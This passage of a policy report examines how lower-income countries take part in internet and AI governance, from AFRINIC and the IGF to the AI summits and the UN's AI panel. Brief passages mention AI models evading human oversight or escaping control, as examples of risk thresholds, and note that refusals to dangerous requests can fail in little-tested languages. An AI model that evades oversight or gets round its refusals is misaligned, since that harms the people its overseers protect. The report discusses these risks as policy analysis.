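AFRINIC's new board set up a committee to rewrite the bylaws, and in August 2026 the committee opened a second round of comments on a draft constitution. Cloud Innovation objected to the committee and to any amendment. At the IGF session, Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, suggested that AFRINIC require arbitration before anyone goes to court. Such a rule might have kept the original contract dispute from affecting the elections, if judges had enforced it.

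The board has also appointed Mike Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN director, as chief executive from 1 January 2027. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reports that the appointment needed the receiver's consent. A judge familiar with the winding-up petition expects it to return to the Supreme Court in February.

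## The Internet Governance Forum: open discussion without decisions

The IGF doesn't allocate internet names or numbers, so it has nothing like AFRINIC's addresses for anyone to fight over. Governments set it up in the Tunis Agenda as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" that can discuss any public policy question about the internet. They also asked it to advise on making access cheaper in developing countries, and to help people from those countries take part in the bodies that make decisions. Its annual meeting ends with summaries known as messages, which nobody has to act on. Governments made the forum permanent in December 2025, and it next meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Kenya will be the first African country to host it twice, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya to reclaim global stage host of 2026 Internet Governance Forum* (2026).

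Some supporters see the forum's lack of power as an advantage. *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the British government, praises the forum for candid conversation that does not have to end in a negotiated text. Governments sent people to WSIS to block unwelcome wording, which gives this view some support. At an IGF workshop, a telecoms regulator can admit that a licensing rule is failing without committing a ministry to anything.

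But an official who can afford only one trip will usually choose a meeting where decisions are made. In 2019 a UN panel on digital cooperation found that few government and business representatives took part in the IGF, especially from small and developing countries.

### The advisory group and the donors

The UN Secretary-General convenes the forum and appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the programme from sessions that participants propose. The 2026 group has 40 members from 40 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the UN's Western group have nine seats each, and Eastern Europe has four. Governments hold 13 seats, while companies, civil society and the technical community hold nine each.

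Africa therefore has as many seats as Western Europe, North America and Australia put together. Equal seats are easier to grant in a group that controls only a conference programme. The categories are also loose. The Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2026 Members* lists Mauritania's government member as a director at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international body that trains officials.

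Voluntary donations to a UN trust fund support the annual meeting and the work between meetings. The fund received about $573,000 in 2006 and $2.16 million in 2025, roughly a third of AFRINIC's revenue that year. Income varies widely from year to year. It fell by more than a third in 2022 and nearly doubled in 2023. The Internet Governance Forum's *Status of donors contributions* lists Finland as the largest donor since 2006, with $2.7 million, followed by the European Commission with $2.6 million, ICANN with $1.6 million, Germany with $1.4 million and the Netherlands with $1.3 million. Ethiopia, the only African government listed, gave $78,324 in 2023, the year after it hosted the meeting.

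Technology companies have given much less. Facebook gave $310,000 over the whole period, less than Finland gave for 2025 alone. ICANN and the joint body of the address registries have together given $2.8 million, more than any single government, although the forum grew out of a dispute over ICANN. There is no public evidence that donors have steered the programme, but the secretariat depends on donations and so has a reason to avoid upsetting donors.

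The donor list records income only, so it does not show how much the forum spends on travel for people from poorer countries.

### Who comes, and who speaks

Attendance has grown a great deal, mostly because people can now join online.

| Meeting | Total participants | On site | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2006 | just over 1,600 | – | – |
| Sharm El Sheikh, 2009 | 1,480 | – | 116 |
| Geneva, 2017 | – | 2,019 | 142 |
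| Berlin, 2019 | almost 3,700 | – | – |
| Addis Ababa, 2022 | 5,120 | 2,520 | 170 |
| Kyoto, 2023 | 9,279 | – | 178 |
| Riyadh, 2024 | over 10,100 | 7,343 | – |
| Lillestrøm, 2025 | over 9,400 | 3,435 | – |

These figures are good for trends but not for fine comparisons. Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer point out that the forum's registration form changed over the years with little effort to keep it consistent. Even headcounts can be uncertain. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017 Attendance & Programme Statistics*, the number of people on site in Geneva could have been 200 higher than the official total.

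The most careful study of attendance is *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021), from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town. It uses the secretariat's registration data for the meetings from 2006 to 2019. Those data differ greatly from the forum's own annual reports, and the UN did not give the researchers its records of who had collected a badge. The researchers call their findings provisional.

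From 2015 to 2019, people from the least developed countries, home to about one in seven people worldwide, made up about 5 per cent of the forum's participants. Their number was highest in 2009, when the forum met in Egypt and 179 attended, 8 per cent of the total. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses found a higher share for 2014, 13 per cent, but doubted that year's data.

They also found that the host country changed who came but had little effect on how many. Most people came from the host's own region because the trip was shorter and cheaper. Recent meetings fit the finding on numbers less well, since Riyadh drew more than twice as many people on site as Lillestrøm did six months later. The host also affects the share of newcomers. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Participation and Programme Statistics* reports that 64 per cent of participants in Addis Ababa were attending for the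 first time. In Lillestrøm in 2025, the share was 36 per cent.

The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2025) gives two sets of regional shares for the meeting in Norway. In one, the Western group has 63 per cent and Africa 10 per cent. In the other, a chart of all participants, the Western group has 50 per cent and Africa 14 per cent. The higher Western figure may cover only people who attended on site, but the forum does not explain the difference. In both sets, more than 70 per cent of participants came from developed countries.

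Governments were the largest group at the Internet Governance Forum in 2009, with 28 per cent of participants to civil society's 19 per cent, according to the forum's *IGF Sharm El Sheikh Attendance Statistics*. In the 2025 chart, civil society is the largest group, with 32 per cent to governments' 27 per cent. In an analysis of African civil society's position, CADE warns against taking that presence for granted just because the totals look healthy.

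Online access removes the cost of the flight and the visa. More than 6,000 people followed the 2025 meeting online, compared with about 2,600 in 2022. At the 2024 meeting in Riyadh, by contrast, most people came in person, and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Participation and Programme Statistics* counts only about 2,800 online. Nigeria, India and Kenya were among the countries with the most online participants in 2025. Groups can also follow sessions together at a remote hub, such as a university room with one good connection. There were 33 hubs in 21 countries in 2025, and two thirds of the hubs were in Africa. None of these figures shows how many online participants got to speak.

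Attendance data for people in the room have the same gap. The registration records that van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses studied do not show who went to which session or who sat on the panel. APC, the network of civil society groups, counted men and women in workshops from 2012 to 2015, but nobody seems to have made a similar count by region or income. In 2025 two organisers, one from Latin America and one from Asia and the Pacific, proposed a workshop on how AI governance could become more inclusive. The Internet Governance Forum's *Applying Two Decades of Multistakeholder Governance to AI* (2025) lists three speakers for it, all from the Western group. That was one session out of 262, and only a count of all of them would show whether it was typical.

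More is known about the work between annual meetings, when small groups write guides and reports. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses counted about 2,300 emails on four of these groups' mailing lists and found that people who had worked for the IGF, including consultants and interns, sent 46.55 per cent of them. Most of the other subscribers wrote rarely or never. The researchers did not read the messages, and many from staff were probably meeting notices, so the count is little evidence of whose ideas were adopted. But it suggests that a small core does the work, and that a volunteer in Lusaka who wants to change a report has to join that core.

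### National and regional forums

People in many countries have copied the format. Caeiro and colleagues found that 162 national, regional and youth forums were active by 2023, more than six times as many as in 2011. The global secretariat recognises a forum if it is open, non-commercial and run by several groups together. The Caribbean forum started in 2005, a year before the first global meeting.

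For people in a poor country, a national forum is more affordable to attend than the global one, and the participants can often settle the matter themselves. They may include the regulator, competing phone companies and their customers. One interviewee from Asia and the Pacific told Caeiro's team that "the value of the IGF actually sits in the NRIs", the national and regional initiatives. The agendas differ too. The team's text analysis of reports from African regional and subregional forums between 2012 and 2023 found that the digital divide was the most common theme, followed by human rights and freedom of expression. At WSIS, African delegates had complained that larger states crowded out such practical matters.

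These forums run on little money. A separate charity, the IGF Support Association, funded 25 initiatives in 2025 and gave priority to national and regional forums. It has allocated $601,000 since it began (IGFSA, 2025).

### Exchange points and community networks

Internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to one another, are the forum's best-known claim to a result in Africa. Without one, an email between customers of two Lusaka providers may travel through Europe, and both providers pay to carry it. Africa had barely 12 working exchange points in 2007, 19 in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 in 2023.

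Caeiro and colleagues credit the IGF with driving this growth. By their account, global sessions explained why exchange points mattered. From 2012 the African regional forums began discussing how to pay for them, and one regional organiser used contacts made there to win a grant. National forums then brought rival providers together with regulators, who clarified whether an exchange point needed a licence or who opened the market to more companies.

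The sequence is plausible, but the study's evidence of cause is weaker than its language suggests. All 48 interviewees had long experience of the IGF, and none had tried the forum and given up. On average, they rated their support for renewing its mandate at 4.9 out of 5. The African Union also ran its own exchange point programme with money from Luxembourg and the European Union, and African internet use was growing fast. Engineers would have built some of these exchange points without a forum. Comparing African countries that held national forums early with similar countries that did not would give a better estimate of how many.

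The example of community networks is better documented. These are small networks that villages or neighbourhoods own and run, usually where phone companies see no profit. They often need a special licence or a share of radio spectrum, so they depend on the regulator. After the 2015 meeting, activists and researchers formed an IGF group on the subject, and Canadian and Swedish aid money supported it from 2016. The group wrote a manual, which Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, cited in its announcement when it recognised community networks in 2020.

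Kenya went further than Brazil in one respect, by creating a licence for community networks and committing to support around 100 of them from its universal service fund, which exists to extend coverage to places the market neglects. African forums had discussed such funds. But no document links Kenya's decision to the IGF as directly as Anatel's does for Brazil, and APC, which had led much of the work at the forum, also dealt with regulators outside it. The clearest documentary evidence of the IGF's influence therefore comes from Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, while the case for Kenya, a lower-income country, depends more on interviews.

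Other examples are harder to date. One interviewee, from Latin America's technical community, could think of seven or eight governments in the region that had passed helpful rules. A 2018 Internet Society study found some kind of enabling rule in seven of them, only two years after the IGF group got its first funding. Telecoms law rarely changes that quickly, so some of those rules probably came before the funding.

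In the exchange point and community network cases, good advice was enough because a national regulator could decide alone and no foreign government or company had to give anything up. Critics who say that the real decisions happen elsewhere have a stronger case on matters that others control. Caeiro and colleagues argue that years of IGF discussion softened positions on the American role in internet names and so helped prepare for the 2016 handover. It may have, but Washington and ICANN controlled the handover. Poorer countries could complain about the arrangement at the forum, but the forum gave them no part in changing it.

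### NETmundial: an open meeting that adopted a text

In April 2014 Brazil showed that an open meeting could also agree on a document when it hosted the NETmundial conference in São Paulo. Its president, Dilma Rousseff, had condemned American surveillance in a speech to the UN the previous September, and then agreed with ICANN's chief executive to hold the conference.

The organisers asked for written proposals, received more than 180, and turned them into a draft. They put it online, where people left more than a thousand comments on particular paragraphs. At the two-day meeting, speakers queued at four microphones: one for governments, one for companies, one for civil society, and one for engineers and academics. The chairs called on each queue in turn, so ministers waited like other speakers. Drafting groups with members from all four categories then revised the text while other participants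 watched without speaking. Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez treat equal speaking time and open consultation in several languages as practices that AI forums should copy.

The chairs declared "rough consensus" without a vote. Under this practice, borrowed from internet engineers, a text can pass despite some objections once the group has heard them. This removed the veto that a determined government had at WSIS. The statement was adopted even though Russia and Cuba objected to the result, India withheld its support, and civil society groups complained that the passage on surveillance was too weak. The organisers postponed other disputes. Net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike, went on a list of subjects for later discussion.

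Brazil gained a good deal from hosting. Rousseff signed the Marco Civil, a Brazilian law on internet users' rights, on the opening day in front of an international audience. The final statement said that mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet, the complaint that had led her to call the meeting. Brazil also showed that a developing country could lead the debate without calling for government control.

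The statement was not binding, however, and had little effect on ICANN. It called for the debate on accountability after the American handover to reach beyond ICANN's own community, but ICANN ran the process largely with its regular participants. The statement also called for a longer mandate for the IGF, and in 2015 the UN renewed it for ten years instead of five. Many others wanted that too, so it is hard to prove that the statement influenced the decision.

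Few lower-income countries could repeat the exercise. Brazil had hosted the IGF in 2007, and its officials, companies, academics and civil society had worked together on internet policy for years in a national steering committee. A second São Paulo meeting in 2024 produced guidelines for running such processes.

### The Policy Network on AI

Participants at the Addis Ababa meeting in 2022 proposed a network on AI, and the IGF launched one the next year. Anyone can join its mailing list and its roughly monthly online meetings. Volunteers do most of the work, with help from a consultant at the secretariat. It has no budget for carrying out its proposals, and the advisory group has to renew the network's mandate every year.

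People from poorer countries take part in the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI). Ten of the 19 volunteers who drafted its key messages and a list of AI forums in 2025 gave addresses in developing countries, including Ghana, the Gambia, Pakistan and Colombia. The network's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) also names contributors and speakers from Kaspersky, Wipro and China Mobile, but none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Volunteers from developing countries can therefore help write recommendations to frontier developers, but those developers are not in the group.

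The network's reports for 2023 and 2024 covered how countries' AI rules fit together, who should be liable for harm, the environment, labour, and gender and race. Testing frontier models was not one of the themes. In 2025 the network focused on its own future, recommending that the IGF make it permanent and that it appoint two leads for each region, help newcomers from the least developed countries find their way in, and publish yearly figures on who contributes. It based this advice on open meetings and a survey with 24 responses, 20 of them from people already active in the IGF. That is thin evidence for a body that describes its network as unmatched in international reach, and it does little to explain why others stay away.

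The network did try to influence a decision in early 2025, when it answered a UN consultation on the planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. It wanted the panel to publish annual reports and short briefs, and it wanted an independent committee with members from several groups to choose the experts. It also proposed that the Dialogue build on the IGF and meet each year in line with it. In August the General Assembly required the panel to report annually, but this was an obvious request that others could also have made. The Assembly attached the Dialogue to UN conferences in Geneva and New York instead, so the network lost on the point that mattered most to its own position. The network's 2025 brief lists its submissions and sessions, but no AI body that adopted one of its recommendations.

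The advisory group reviewed more than 60 proposals and chose AI as the topic of one of four policy networks for 2026, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). It also merged the forum's separate groups on best practice into these networks, which should leave volunteers with fewer meetings to follow. But the advisory group did not meet to pick facilitators until late June. In July, when the Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva, the AI network was still preparing to start its work for the year, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence*.

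## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The frontier developers missing from the IGF's AI network do attend the AI summits, which a different government hosts each time. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. At Bletchley, governments and companies mainly discussed the dangers of frontier models. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the official subject was development. Between those two summits, the number of countries signing the non-binding final texts tripled, and the number of lower-income countries among them rose from five to 21.

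| Summit | Signatories | Lower-income countries | Text | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 5 | Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of frontier AI | To support independent testing of their next models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | Seoul Declaration, with a statement on safety science | Sixteen companies pledged to publish the level of risk they would not accept |
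| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | 5 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | – |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 8 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Nothing new on frontier risk; 37 technology companies joined a coalition on AI's environmental impact |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | 21 | New Delhi Declaration | To share data on how people use AI, and to evaluate models in more languages |

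All counts of countries by income use the World Bank's July 2025 income groups and treat Ethiopia as low-income. Ukraine was still lower-middle-income when the Bletchley and Seoul summits met, and counting it that way would add one country to the lower-middle-income total for each summit.

Reported counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers range from 86 to more than 90, because governments kept joining and some reports left out the two international organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave 86 countries and two organisations as of 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and India's IT ministry announced a total of 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The table shows the endorsers as of that date. Their names come from the official list in the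 Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), plus Costa Rica and Guatemala, which joined too late to be listed.

India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. All but the Philippines signed again in Paris, along with Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal. But most of the new signatories in Paris were European, so lower-income countries' share of the signatory countries fell from 18 per cent at Bletchley to 14 per cent. Their share rose to 24 per cent in New Delhi, where Nepal, Tanzania and Mozambique were among the newcomers. Neither South Africa nor Nigeria, which had signed at all three earlier summits, is on India's list of signatories. The World Bank's two lowest income groups contain about 75 economies, so most lower-income countries have never signed a summit text.

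### The host's powers

The host chooses the theme, sends the invitations and manages the drafting. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain published five objectives two months before the summit, four of them about frontier risk and how to reduce it, and brought together about 150 people. France used a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. India also had working groups, and it accredited events run by other organisations and admitted the general public.

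*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares these arrangements and points out that the summit series has no secretariat, no open procedure for choosing hosts and nobody to check whether governments keep their promises. This makes taking part harder. An official who has learned how ICANN's working groups operate can use that knowledge for years, but a small ministry has to learn a new host's methods for every summit.

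Governments also settle the text before their leaders arrive, so delegates who first raise a point at the summit are too late to change it. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that EU states received on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met in New Delhi. It differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar and the blanks left for the number and names of the signatories. The draft is marked "revised" on its cover, so some governments had probably already asked for changes. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments finished approving the Paris statement four days before that summit opened.

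This makes signing easy. A government can endorse a summit declaration by email, without the long negotiating sessions of WSIS, but it lacks the bargaining power that consensus gave poorer governments there. At an AI summit, a government that dislikes the text declines to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, where 58 countries signed anyway.

A country's refusal to sign therefore matters only if the host wants its signature. India had good reason to want the United States to sign, but much less reason to worry about the absence of Djibouti, which signed in Paris but not in New Delhi.

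### What India gained

India's standing in the summit series rose quickly. It was not among the ten countries that, with the EU, agreed a plan on the second day at Bletchley for testing frontier models with the main developers. In 2025 it co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and a year later it hosted the summit in New Delhi.

As host, India could choose the subject. The New Delhi Declaration opens its main text with access to AI resources, and its other themes include skills, science and energy use. India's working groups produced a charter on spreading access to AI, which the declaration's signatories "take note of". The summit drew the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and investors pledged more than $200 billion, largely for data centres and other projects in India. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* puts the pledges at $250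 billion.

India clearly influenced the New Delhi agenda, since another host would probably not have built a summit around development. But governments in Paris had already put access to AI first among their six priorities. As co-chair in Paris, India may deserve some credit for that too, though France had its own reasons for wanting a broader summit.

India had less influence over the companies and the United States. The developers promised to report on how people use AI and to help test it in more languages, but neither promise gives India or any other government a right to examine a model before release. India could get the United States to sign the declaration because the declaration required nothing of it. *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026) reports that a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit "We totally reject global governance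 of AI".

Other lower-income countries would find it hard to follow India's example because they have no market of 1.4 billion people to attract chief executives. Brazil's advantages as host of NETmundial were just as hard to copy. Organising costs are a smaller but real obstacle. Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the 2027 summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which is more than AFRINIC's entire revenue in 2025.

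### More signatures, weaker texts

One explanation for the growth in signatures is that governments had dropped frontier models from the agenda and stopped discussing anything difficult. The summit texts do change in the way this explanation predicts.

| Summit | Testing frontier models | Risk thresholds | Access for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Ten governments, the EU and developers plan tests before and after release, and some sharing of results | None agreed; participants discuss "gates" a model must pass before release | General support for building skills and capacity |
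| Seoul | Ministers back outside evaluation and shared testing guidelines | Ministers plan to define thresholds, with proposals due before Paris | Joint research and training with developing countries |
| Paris | Only praise for the earlier summits' work | None | First of six priorities, with a platform for public interest AI |
| New Delhi | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None | Main theme, with a voluntary charter |

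At Bletchley, governments planned to share a model's test results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the model would be in use, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This could have mattered a great deal to poor countries. Kessara, the invented country whose digital ministry has six staff, could never run such tests itself, but it could read the results and warn its banks. The plan to share results does not reappear in the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi texts.

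A risk threshold is the point at which a model would be too dangerous to use without extra protection. The ministers in Seoul gave examples, such as a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group to make biological weapons, or one that could evade human oversight. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but contains no thresholds. The words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The word "voluntary" appears there ten times, but it does not appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

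This is good evidence that the texts became weaker as the list of signatories grew. It does not show that lower-income countries caused the change, or that they had more say when the texts were stronger. The ten countries that agreed the testing plan at Bletchley were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The same ten signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and the plan for a network of safety institutes. The group did not include Brazil, China or any lower-income country, so lower-income countries had no influence over testing to lose after Bletchley.

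Five of them did sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, the most detailed text on frontier risk from any summit, which suggests that poorer governments were willing to discuss such risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* included them among the 27 nations that would work together on risk thresholds.

The change of government in Washington is a more likely cause. The Paris summit opened three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the "deregulatory fever, anti-safety narratives" around it. France and India also had reason to talk less about danger because they wanted to promote their own AI industries. Four summits are too few to separate these explanations. Still, the United States had helped to write the testing plan in 2023, and without American support there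 was little point in asking smaller countries to adopt one.

Frontier AI remained a topic in New Delhi, where summit panels covered AI safety and researchers met at separate events such as AI Safety Connect. The companies' promise on languages is also a safety measure, though its name does not make that obvious. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has hardly tested, and many such languages are spoken in lower-income countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that companies and governments will develop test data for under-represented languages and cultures.

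In Seoul, the ministers had already asked for testing methods that take account of the world's different languages and cultures. The ten leaders' statement on safety science, signed a day earlier, did not mention languages. The wider group may therefore have added something useful, although Japan, South Korea and Singapore had the same interest in languages and the drafts do not show who proposed the request. But the New Delhi commitment is weak, because companies choose their own tools and methods and report their progress through a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7.

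### Trade show or development summit

Critics of the New Delhi summit mostly accept that more people could attend. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries, counted over half a million participants, while Alanoca and Okolo give 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. They object that the public had little contact with the people making decisions. On the day Modi spoke, with heads of state and chief executives present, organisers kept civil society out of the venue.

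Hickok and three colleagues say such meetings often resemble trade shows, and that civil society groups are now invited to speak on panels but are still largely excluded from setting the agenda. Three of the four also wrote the article recommending the WSIS+20 sounding board, and they ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people. They have an interest in more access for groups like theirs, but the exclusion they describe is documented.

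Other complaints were about the organisation. Davison reports that some 50,000 people crowded into the main venue, many looking for work or funding, and that queues and traffic made some speakers miss their panels. Delegates told her that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in hotels. Someone from a small African NGO could attend the conference but would have needed an invitation to these dinners. Alanoca and Okolo cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who pointed out that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

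The organisers' supporters can answer that most countries came to discuss development, which the earlier summits had neglected. The chair's summary of Bletchley supports this. It lists eight ambitious ideas for later summits, and the last is making sure that as many people as possible benefit from AI. It also acknowledges that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Participants had raised these concerns, but the summit's main results were about testing and science.

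The South Centre's paper argues that India put the concerns of developing countries at the centre for the first time. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison that this was a "third way", distinct from American faith in unchecked innovation and Europe's emphasis on regulation. Research ICT Africa says that debates about safety tend to neglect harms already common in its region, such as AI-generated hate and interference in elections. A minister dealing with these harms now may see the risk of future models escaping human control as other people's priority.

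This argument is a fair defence of the choice of subject, but it defends the results less well. Research ICT Africa, which supports the development agenda, found the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The declaration leaves open who will pay for the computing power and networks that poorer countries lack. In New Delhi the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries, but the declaration does not mention it. It also omits the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which governments had endorsed in Paris. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls this omission striking, because the UN system is supposed to coordinate AI governance mainly through the panel and the dialogue.

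The choice between frontier safety and development is also partly a false one, because poor countries need both affordable AI and warnings when a new model can break into their banks. The Bletchley summit offered a little help with warnings, and the New Delhi summit offered a little with affordable access.

### What survived the summits

#### Safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test frontier models, and other countries then set up their own. The ten countries that signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, along with the EU, said they wanted to link these institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya, its only lower-income founding member, had not signed the leaders' declaration, so it joined a network whose purpose others had already defined.

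Members have run joint tests, including one of models in ten languages, among them Swahili and Telugu. That test fits what the Seoul ministers asked for, and it helps people in Kenya and India if developers act on the results. At the end of 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network can share methods, but it cannot make a developer submit a model. Most members' access to models depends on agreements with companies, which a Kenyan official is in a poor position to negotiate alone.

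At Bletchley, Britain said its institute would help other countries develop their own testing capability, and the whole group of ten said it would look to support developing countries. Kenya's membership is the most concrete result of these promises so far. It gives Kenya a presence and some voice among the people who design the tests, though most lower-income governments have neither.

#### The International AI Safety Report

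The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the writing, and each participating country could send a representative to an advisory panel. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full report was published in January 2025, and its advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

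The International AI Safety Report is the longest-lasting product of the summits' safety strand, and it is free to read, which helps ministries that cannot hire their own experts. Lower-income countries have limited influence over it. Panel members comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in, which protects the science from governments, including powerful ones. Panel seats also went to the countries invited to Bletchley, so India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda could each nominate a member, while most African governments could not. Governments at the Paris and New Delhi summits did not mention the report in their final texts.

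#### Money and shared resources

Summit hosts have announced money for development from the start. At Bletchley, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others put £80 million into a programme for AI in Africa. In Paris, backers committed $400 million to Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI. Its related platform had nine founding countries, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Four of them were Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India, a much higher proportion of lower-income countries than in the safety strand. Having money committed on the first day was also an improvement on the Digital Solidarity Fund that African governments had sought at WSIS. But being a founder does not show how much say a country has over the spending, or how much money it will receive.

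The New Delhi summit produced plans for sharing resources but no comparable fund. The signatories noted a Trusted AI Commons, which would collect tools and benchmarks for checking AI systems, and a Global AI Impact Commons, which would help countries copy successful uses of AI. The plans also include a network of scientific institutions, guides on retraining workers, and principles for saving energy. Working groups have published several of these documents. In March 2026, Hickok and colleagues found that many of the initiatives were still at an early stage.

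By late 2026, the safety strand had a working network and two full editions of the report. The development strand had the $400 million from Paris and a set of documents from New Delhi, but nobody is responsible for reporting on what happened next. If Senegal's government wanted to know how much of that money had reached West Africa, it would have to ask Current AI, because the next summit's host has no duty to find out.

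### The plan for Geneva

The next two summits after New Delhi are due to be held in rich countries. Switzerland will host the first in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress "for all" and to encourage safe and responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will help to shape the programme and recruit senior participants, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

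In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, said that one of the questions Switzerland would emphasise was the participation of everyone in AI, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The outline published in August does not mention travel grants or developing countries, although "for all" could cover those countries. Alanoca and Okolo want the Swiss to help participants with visas and with the cost of staying in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

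Geneva has some advantages for poorer governments. Many of them already have diplomats there, and the ITU's annual AI for Good meeting will take place around the same time, so one trip could cover both. But diplomats who also cover trade, health and human rights may have little time to prepare, and during WSIS some smaller states had no mission in the city.

The Swiss plan a series of events and consultations, called the Road to Geneva, that will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) describes an early exchange, an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich on 1 April 2026 that two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate, and an online call that had drawn 55 submissions. Both ran under the Chatham House rule, so the summary reports what people suggested without naming them. This may have made participants more candid, but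 it also means outsiders probably won't be able to tell whether a proposal from Kenya or Bangladesh ends up in the Geneva declaration.

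## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Proposals are easier to trace at the UN because governments put many of their statements on the public record. The UN's talks on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. In it, they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a yearly dialogue about governing it. They agreed on the details almost a year later, adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

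### What the two bodies may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and write one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their work must be relevant to policy, but they may not tell governments what to do.

Governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts discuss AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for up to two days a year. The meeting alternates between Geneva and New York and is held alongside another UN conference. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary.

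The General Assembly gave neither body the power to make rules, examine a model or demand information from a developer. Military AI is outside both mandates. The Assembly gave them no budget either, so the UN Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

### The forty experts

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to publish criteria for the Panel, hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 names to the General Assembly. The resolution required him to seek expertise in AI and related fields, balance the membership by region and sex, and consider government nominees. No country or employer could have more than two members, UN staff were ineligible, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

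The table sorts them by UN regional group and by the same income groups as the summit signatories.

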